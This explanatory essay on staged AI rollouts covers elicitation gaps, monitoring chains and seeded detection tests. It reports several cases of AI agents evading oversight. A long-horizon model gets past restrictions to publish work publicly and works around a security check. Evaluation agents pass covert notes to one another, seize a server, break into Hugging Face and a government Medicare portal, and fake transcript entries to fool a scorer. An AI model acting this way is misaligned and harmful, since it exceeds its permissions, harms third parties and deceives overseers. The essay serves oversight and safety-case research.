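A developer also doesn't always know who is using an account. One criminal group used a stolen access key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In the pox virus case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. Vetting the account holder doesn't screen people who use a stolen key, and their activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

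Sometimes the restricted stage ends without any decision by the developer. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

### Can vetted experts stand in for attackers?

A company's own staff and the partners it knows well are the safest first users, but they are also the least likely to reveal what a malicious person would do. To observe that, the developer has to give malicious people access, and any one of them might succeed in causing harm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, raised a similar objection in Nolan's article. He said gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have fully dealt with them.

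*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board should choose the early users, to bring in a wider range of uses than the developer would think of. This could well reveal unexpected accidents and some ordinary misuse, but no responsible board would knowingly admit someone who wanted to start an epidemic.

The usual reply is that trusted experts can play the attacker. If a hundred virologists each seriously try to get dangerous help and all fail, the rule of three puts the chance of success below about 3% per attempt. The virologists also report any weakness they find, so the developer can fix it before anyone uses it to do harm. For a single-event risk, expert testing is clearly better than waiting for a real attacker.

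The 3% applies only to attempts like theirs, though. Experts imitate attackers somebody has already imagined. If Anthropic had asked them to play novices looking for a known weapon, they might have found that its filter worked well, but would have learned nothing about state-linked scientists with grant applications. Experts also have less time than a real team, which may work for months with its own laboratory and several companies' models, and they cannot build a weapon to test the advice.

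Testers may also fear that the developer will withdraw their access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that a neutral board that controlled access would help. Even with such a board, testing would not show how many real attackers there are, because experts who try to break a model on request provide no evidence about how many other people want to.

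### Which cases matter for catastrophic risk?

A misuse case matters here if it contradicts something the safety case relies on. The biological cases do this in two ways. They revealed a kind of user for whom Anthropic had not designed its filter. They also showed that a developer can't assume a refusal ends the attempt, because the covert platform could pass a blocked question to another company's model. Even if none of these scientists meant any harm, someone who did could use the same route.

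In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese company was using Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. The company used them to talk to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The fraud was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it showed a problem that could also affect the detection of catastrophic misuse. No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship app. A filter that judges conversations one at a time could also miss a weapons project if each conversation looked harmless.

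Totals are less useful. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026 and found that 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure describes ordinary cybercrime and doesn't show how often people attempt something far worse. Neither do the published case studies, which Anthropic chose because they were notable or new.

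The absence of reports is the least informative evidence. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have found the weaker models good enough, or investigators may have missed something. For Mythos, a simpler explanation is that the general public has no access to it.

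## What do users find a model can do that testers missed?

A safety case sometimes rests on the claim that a model cannot do a particular dangerous thing, no matter who asks. Testers check this by trying to make the model do it. They call this elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training or repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do.

A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers asked badly, provided the wrong tools or stopped too early. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that score and what the model could achieve with the best possible help. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report the abilities of AI models, argues that when researchers don't report how they elicited an ability, their claim is really about the test setup.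 It cites work by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which better elicitation on certain tasks made much more difference than a newer version of the model.

A model can also score above its real ability if it saw the answers in training or cheated the scoring, and then its score is not a lower bound on what it can do.

### Where the gap comes from

The easiest way to get more out of a model is to ask it a better question. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that people then gave at least one of these problems to two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, and that both proved the result in their ordinary chat interfaces. These people had the advantage of knowing that a proof existed, but the two models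 had the ability before anyone was known to have used it.

Users also develop methods that testers lack. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a collection of unsolved research problems for testing AI models. Human Progress' *First AI solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* quotes Epoch's announcement that an AI had solved one for the first time, a 2019 conjecture that the two people who proposed it had repeatedly failed to settle. According to AI Beat's blog post *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026), two users guided GPT-5.4 Pro to the solution with a prompting routine they had built up on similar problems. Epoch's standard test gives a model four runs per problem and a million tokens (word fragments) of output per run. Epoch says in *About FrontierMath* (2026) that it hopes to try copying the techniques behind recent AI discoveries in mathematics.

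What a model can do also depends on the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, which passes it information, runs its tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models, using tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. This figure leaves out attempts that a software bug interrupted; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the difference.

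On the harder tasks, Anthropic's most capable model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models. A scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer beat the simplest one for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. Testers therefore can't rely on one scaffold for every model.

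The difference was even larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% on the same games with a second harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories into summaries. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with the reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the second harness, far above the best result with the standard one.

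This was a fairly ordinary configuration that a non-expert could find, because OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, and ARC Prize still reports both because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. But someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs the higher score, because a tester using the standard harness would measure a weaker system than the one customers already use.

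### Money, time and repeated attempts

Testers usually limit how much text a model may read and write on each task, because every token costs money. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised those limits and measured how scores changed. On 12 very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average across six models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about the same. The gains varied widely between models.

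Extra tokens made almost no difference on medical questions or on one of the two programming tests. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the test didn't measure the most they could do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of large token budgets, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

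Allowing several submissions per task raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised them by 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when it didn't. A person breaking into a computer network usually sees quickly whether an attempt has worked, while someone trying to make a toxin has to wait for a laboratory result and may misread it. Results from tests with instant feedback are therefore probably a better guide to hacking than to biology.

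FrontierMath Erdős, a test that Epoch AI introduced in September 2026, shows more clearly how money and repetition affect what a model can do. Nobody had settled any of its 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by August 2026, so no known answer can leak from the training data. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check, so a wrong argument cannot pass. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 and four other models settled none.

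Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. It reports that all the attempts together settled five conjectures and cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that the model had disproved one of the other three during the official run, but the disproof cost $405, so it did not count. The remaining two were each settled in one attempt out of three. If that is their true success rate, a single attempt has a two-thirds chance of missing each of them.

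Epoch also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five on each, and all of them failed. These failures make it unlikely that Astra could easily settle a large share of the 56, but they are much weaker evidence about any one conjecture. By the calculation behind the rule of three, five failures in a row rule out only success rates above 45% per attempt. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Not all of these solutions came from Astra, so they cannot be added to its score, but they confirm that several of the conjectures Epoch's testers failed on could be solved.

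The gap can also widen after release without any change to the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, mainly for tasks that involve reasoning about what other people believe. Across 72 runs, this brought the weaker models much closer to the performance of far stronger ones. The stronger model works out the structure of the task once, and the weaker one can then reuse the scaffold. The weaker models still failed some of the hardest cases, such as those that combine several layers of belief with deception. In a staged rollout, an estimate of a model's ability that was accurate at one stage may be too low at the next, because somebody has used a newer model to write a scaffold for the old one.

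### How often would testers see a rare ability?

Suppose that an ability appears once in 10,000 varied attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once is then about 3% in 300 tests and 95% in 30,000 uses. The last column of the table assumes that the developer recognises only one in ten of the successes:

| How often the ability appears | Seen in 300 tests | Appears in 30,000 uses | Developer finds out from 30,000 uses |
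|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 attempts | 26% | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 attempts | 3% | 95% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 attempts | 0.3% | 26% | 3% |

Users make many more attempts than testers, but the developer loses much of that advantage if its staff recognise few of the successes. The 30,000 uses also have to be real attempts at the task, and for a dangerous ability it may take many millions of ordinary conversations to get that many.

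Testers can learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each prompt will produce a harmful answer, instead of recording one answer per prompt. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries will almost always look safe if a tester tries it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated these probabilities and found that the risk from the most dangerous prompt rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so testers can use the pattern in a small sample to predict the risk in a larger one.

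In their method, the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by about the same factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor twice more gives about 1 in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. Testers who tried 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful answer, but the trend in the probabilities would have given them a clear warning of the risk at 100,000.

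When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, which are now long out of date. Most of the forecasts were for stand-ins for real harm, such as the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. The method assumes that users' prompts resemble the testers' and that attackers do not learn from their failures. It can correct for a test that was too small, but not for a user with a better scaffold or an idea that no tester had.

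### Does the developer find out?

A developer learns of a user's discovery only if someone recognises it in the logs or the user reports it. Mathematicians have good reason to report theirs. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. The same model settled none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. The problems are different, so the results don't contradict each other, but anyone who judged the model by its 0% score alone would have underestimated it.

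Adamczewski and Bloom also repeat a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that people announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many attempts a success took. One success is enough to disprove a claim that a model can't do something, however many failures came before it, but estimating how often the model succeeds requires counting the failures too.

A user who gets useful help with a pathogen has good reason not to report it, so developers have to look for such cases in their logs, which only help if someone understands them in time. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

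### A model that OpenAI took out of use

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and a limited number of people inside the company were using it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes what happened during that use.

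Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the closed environment OpenAI ran it in. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. Because a model that gives up after a few minutes never shows what it could do in an hour, the new model's persistence also revealed an ability the tests had missed.

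In one case, OpenAI staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model, a task that outside researchers treat as a public competition. They told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the competition's instructions, which were to post results on the public website GitHub. After about an hour, it got past the restrictions that should have prevented this and posted its work. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced.

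In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. When a security check stopped its first attempt, it worked around the check. It stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI's controls evaluated actions one at a time, but each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

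OpenAI paused internal access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It added a monitor that examined each run as a whole instead of single actions. The monitor could pause the run and alert the user, who decided whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

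To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

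This is probably the clearest published example of a restricted stage working as intended. A small group of users revealed a problem, and OpenAI paused access and tested its repairs before letting people use the model again. But the account is OpenAI's own, and it omits the number of runs, the number of unwanted actions and the share that the safeguards caught before and after the changes. The replays were also an easy test in one respect, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying failures of the same kind. OpenAI acknowledges that the replays were imperfect, since the model does not behave identically each time and staff could not reconstruct every environment exactly.

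In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the report, but argues that it treated only the symptoms. He thinks the model still prioritizes finishing its task over following its instructions, and that OpenAI mostly got better at catching it. He also notes that the report does not explain why the earlier monitoring caught the problem only afterwards. The model had announced what it was doing, and he points out that if it had broken out for other reasons, people might never have heard of it.

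Even in this successful case, the model had already published a training method outside the company without authorisation before OpenAI responded. This did little harm, but if the action had caused a catastrophe, a pause afterwards would have come too late.

### What follows for a claim that a model is unable to do something

One verified success refutes a claim that the model lacks a capability, whatever the earlier test scores were. That doesn't show a catastrophe is likely, because a person may still need materials, skill and other kinds of help, and the developer may have safeguards that block the dangerous use. But the safety case now has to rely on those safeguards, and it can claim at most that they rarely fail.

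The absence of reported successes is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a single confirmed success. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain ability, and that the ability, if it exists, appears once in 10,000 attempts. After 300 failed tests, the chance is still 9.7%. After 30,000 serious attempts by users with no success, it falls to about 0.6% if staff would have recognised every success, but only to 7.6% if they would have recognised one in ten. If the ability appears once in 10 million attempts, the chance stays at almost 10% even with perfect recognition.

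These calculations still assume that users are trying everything that could work. If an ability depends on a scaffold that nobody has written yet, or on a budget that no user in the stage can afford, it will appear at a rate of zero however long the stage lasts. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how performance changes with the budget instead of giving a single score. If performance is still rising when the testers run out of money, they can't conclude that the model has reached its limit. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but only for the scaffold and tools they used.

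## What does a stage show about whether monitoring would catch a serious event?

When a developer calls a stage clean, it knows of no serious event, either because none happened or because nobody noticed. Monitoring has to catch what comes before a catastrophe, such as a determined attempt to get help with a weapon or a model leaving the environment it is supposed to work in. A developer can learn during a stage how good its monitoring is, even if no catastrophe occurs.

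Monitoring depends on a series of steps. A log has to record the activity, and a filter or a person has to flag it. Someone then has to read the alert, understand it and escalate it to people with the authority to act. Those people have to stop the activity before it causes harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the logs record 95% of serious events and that filters flag 90% of those. Staff read and correctly understand 80% of what the filters flag, and in 90% of those cases the right person hears of it and stops it in time. The share of serious events that the developer stops is then

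0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.62

So monitoring misses 38% of serious events, although no link fails more than one time in five. Raising the weakest link from 80% to 95% would increase the share caught to 73%, compared with 64% if the logs were improved from 95% to 99%.

Each of these percentages applies only to events that got through the earlier links. A developer that measures the links separately, on different test events, may overestimate the total. For instance, filter tests normally use fully logged activity, but an event that is only partly logged is probably harder to flag and to understand.

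Improving one step of monitoring can also make the next step less effective. Suppose that 10 of 10 million conversations are serious, and that a filter flags 90% of these and 0.1% of the others. Staff would receive nine real alerts among about 10,000 false ones, and a team that can read 100 alerts a day would need more than three months to read them all. A more sensitive filter that flagged all ten serious conversations and 1% of the others would add one real alert and about 90,000 false ones.

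### How much is silence worth?

Suppose that before a stage begins there is a 10% chance that it will include a serious event. If monitoring catches a share *c* of such events and the stage is quiet, the chance that one happened anyway is

0.1 × (1 − *c*) / (0.1 × (1 − *c*) + 0.9)

| Share of serious events that monitoring catches | Chance that a quiet stage included one |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
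| 10% | 9% |
| 60% | 4% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

In every row, the developer detects no serious event. That is good evidence only if the developer already has good evidence that its monitoring would catch one.

Poor monitoring also makes quiet stages more common. In this example, a stage is quiet 94% of the time if the developer catches 60% of serious events, and 99% of the time if the developer catches 10%. If a gate requires only that the last stage was quiet, the developer with worse monitoring is slightly more likely to pass.

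A lack of reported events during a stage can be informative even if staff couldn't have stopped a serious event in time, as long as they would have discovered it before deciding whether to move to the next stage.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the chain

In July 2026, AI agents (models working on their own with tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during internal evaluations of the agents' hacking ability, not during a stage of a public rollout. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the most the agents could do. Most of the agents ran on a research model the company never intended to release.

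The case still tested OpenAI as an organisation, because staff read the alerts, decided what they meant and had the power to stop a run. A public service has different filters and probably some different staff, so we can't use the case to estimate a detection rate for customers' use. But a company that hesitates to stop its own test may well hesitate longer before cutting off paying customers.

The first signals came in May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had not intended them to communicate this way. By 26 May, some had also used the server to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both around the same time. The early steps of monitoring had worked, at least in part, but more than a month later the leaders responsible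 for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the notes.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software server as a message board and to move through the network. This diagnosis was largely correct, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before the alert, and they kept that control for another week.

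The server crashed late on 4 July because the agents' activity overloaded it. The next day, responders found that agents had taken it over. The responders shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, later studied what followed as outside investigators. Both organizations study AI safety. The runs they examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) began at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet about three hours later and had a new message board before the end of the next day.

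Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring caught the intrusion by connecting several signals, but only after the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

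OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, this time about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios noted that these included credentials for the security monitoring tool.

On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. As the programmer Simon Willison points out, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials in response. On the same day, OpenAI published its account of pausing its long-running internal model. The pause was a good response, but it evidently didn't show that OpenAI would handle the next case equally well.

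Recognition came about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May, 23 days after the alert of 27 June and nine days after the intrusion began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That is fair for the week of the intrusion. In May and June, however, people saw the signals and didn't stop the activity, which better filters alone would not have fixed.

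OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the intrusion: the observation in May, the alert in June and the investigation in early July. If each had an independent 62% chance of leading to an adequate response, as in the example above, all three would fail only about 6% of the time. This case is well known because the response failed, so we can't use it to estimate OpenAI's real rate. But a shared cause seems more likely than three separate pieces of bad luck. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Staff also might understandably not have worried about attack-like activity in a test that asked models to attack things.

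### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. It reports that its filters for dangerous cyber requests, when tested, would have flagged the high-risk outputs from ExploitGym. It also reports that in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in Codex cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. An optional review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

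The last result is better than it may sound, because a long attack involves many dangerous actions and one flag can be enough if somebody acts on it. But OpenAI ran these tests after the incident, when it knew what it was looking for, and two of the three results are preliminary. Customers also don't always use the optional review system.

The claim is mainly about flagging and prevention, but the alert of 27 June failed at a later step. In the example above, a perfect filter would raise the total only from 62% to 68%. OpenAI also says its newer monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A day is enough time if the people who receive the alert stop the run, but in June the recipients let it continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules for such decisions.

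Wijk and colleagues do not settle whether monitoring would catch a serious event, because their agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated. They did establish how much the monitoring had missed. About 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

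The investigators also checked the records, which the rest of the monitoring depends on. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had gaps, so they had only a little over 90% of that activity on record. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had made to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The false entries that the investigators found were all small and obvious, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

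OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These may be different records, but a developer that relies on its logs should know which records an agent can change.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working through the records. They used about $400,000 worth of computing to have AI agents read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators also knew that an attack had taken place and when, which staff monitoring a stage usually don't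 know.

### The Medicare portal

A smaller case shows how long an event can go unnoticed after logs record it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

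Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government gave to parliament. After a review of past evaluation and training runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September. The agency's staff first read the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

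For about 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI didn't know what had happened. For the other 29 or so, it knew but didn't tell the agency. It told the Australian government that it had spent that time checking the facts. The email then went to a public inbox that also received hoaxes and that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

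Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed the affected parties much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The agency had not found the breach through its own monitoring in nearly three months. Kwon described the breach as not very sophisticated, so it was not unusually hard to detect.

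If OpenAI had checked at a gate at the end of July whether its agents had broken into any government websites that June, it would have missed this breach. A check in August would have included it, because somebody had searched the same logs again. A new search can therefore overturn a clean record as long as the logs exist, and a developer that deletes them early loses the chance to correct the record.

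Searching old logs can uncover many incidents and correct the count, but it can't undo the harm they caused. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents. In October, it said it was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents.

### Faults that many users could see

Both OpenAI cases involved internal tests, where few outsiders could have noticed a problem early. A public service has millions of users who might notice one, but that doesn't guarantee quick discovery either. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The faults overlapped in August and early September and sometimes made the models' answers worse.

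One fault sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of the people using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began.

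Users complained, but their complaints were hard to tell apart from the ordinary ones any AI service receives. Anthropic's regular tests missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules protect users, but they also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong.

The faults were minor compared with a catastrophe, and they were easier to discover in one respect, because the people affected wanted Anthropic to know, unlike someone getting help with a weapon. If a fault can last a month when so many people are willing to report it, a developer can learn very little about rare, deliberate misuse from a few weeks without complaints.

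### Measuring detection with seeded tests

A developer can insert a seeded test, a harmless imitation of a dangerous event, to see whether monitoring and staff respond, without waiting for a real event. Because the developer knows when and where it inserted the test, it can tell if monitoring and staff miss it, which it can't do for real events.

The arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three, but the numbers are manageable. If monitoring catches 95% of events like the seeded ones, the chance that it catches 59 out of 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if it does catch all 59, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 95%:

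| Seeded tests, all caught | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 74% |
| 29 | above 90% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

One miss raises the number of tests needed for the 95% rate from 59 to 93. Either number of tests would fit into a stage of a few months, whereas directly showing that a catastrophe is rare enough would take billions of uses.

The result holds only for events like those the developer seeded. Suppose that half of real serious events resemble the seeded ones, and monitoring catches 95% of these. The other half are of a kind nobody thought to imitate, and monitoring catches 10% of them. The overall rate is about 53%. If the chance of a serious event during the stage was 10% beforehand and monitoring detects none, there is still a 5% chance that one took place. A developer that assumed monitoring catches 95% of all serious events would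 calculate about 0.6%.

The conditions of the tests matter as much as their content. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether this affected OpenAI's response, but Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. If only 6 of 59 seeded tests take place at weekends and staff catch them all, those 6 tests alone support a weekend detection rate of only about 61%.

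A seeded test also has to continue until staff decide whether to stop the work. If it ends when somebody acknowledges the alert, OpenAI's staff would have passed on 27 June, since they investigated and correctly identified much of what was happening. A fuller test would give staff evidence with a plausible innocent explanation and make them choose whether to stop something valuable. It would work only if they didn't know it was a test. A manager who did know could restart the work afterwards, but the developer would still lose some time and money, so companies are likely to avoid such tests.

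Realistic tests can also expose practical obstacles. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. A rehearsal with similar material would have revealed this problem before the attack. OpenAI now plans to add decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated probes that check whether its controls work.

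Each test should record how long each step took as well as whether it succeeded. On 11 July, agents went from first accessing Hugging Face's internal data to running commands on its servers in about eleven and a half hours. A team that always responds, but takes a day to do so, would get a perfect score on a test without a time limit and would have been too late to stop the agents from running those commands.

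Real events can be used to check the seeded tests if outsiders find some of them independently. Suppose monitoring found 40 cases of misuse in a stage, and victims, journalists or other companies reported 20, including 12 of the same cases. Monitoring then caught 60% of the cases that outsiders found. If those 20 are a fair sample of all cases, the 40 are about 60% of the total, which is roughly 67. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

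Outside reports can work well for detecting fraud or spam, because many victims report it. But outsiders mostly find misuse that has already hurt somebody. Preparations to cause an epidemic may have no victims until the epidemic starts, so a developer must rely mostly on its seeded tests and its guesses about what those tests leave out.

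## How does real use test the assumptions behind a safety case?

A safety case for an AI agent depends partly on conditions outside the model. A coding agent may be safe enough for 200 engineers who check its work, but not for a million strangers who let it run overnight. Premises about who uses a system, with what tools, where and at what scale are its deployment-context assumptions. For an agent, a short list might look like this:

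| Assumption | Example of a premise | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted users | Only staff of 20 vetted companies use the agent | Somebody outside those companies uses a valid key |
| Tools and data | The agent can read the customer database but not change it | The agent changes a record |
| Network access | The agent's machine cannot reach the internet | The machine loads a public web page |
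| Length of run | No run lasts longer than an hour | A run lasts six hours |
| Human review | A person reviews every consequential action | Users approve actions faster than they could read them |
| Number of copies | At most 50 copies run at once, and they work separately | Two copies exchange files |

Every observation in the last column could occur in a week without any harm.

Engineers of automated cars write down similar conditions. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker claims it can drive safely, for example on dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 kilometres an hour. The claim doesn't cover snow, so the car should not drive itself in snow and should stop safely if snow begins to fall. To add night driving, the maker needs new evidence.

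The idea carries over only partly to AI agents. A car can measure its speed and detect rain, and a developer can measure how long an agent runs and which addresses it contacts. But no sensor can detect whether a user who claims to be a medical researcher is one. A safety case that relies mostly on measurable conditions is easier to prove wrong, so it is more convincing if it survives a stage of the rollout.

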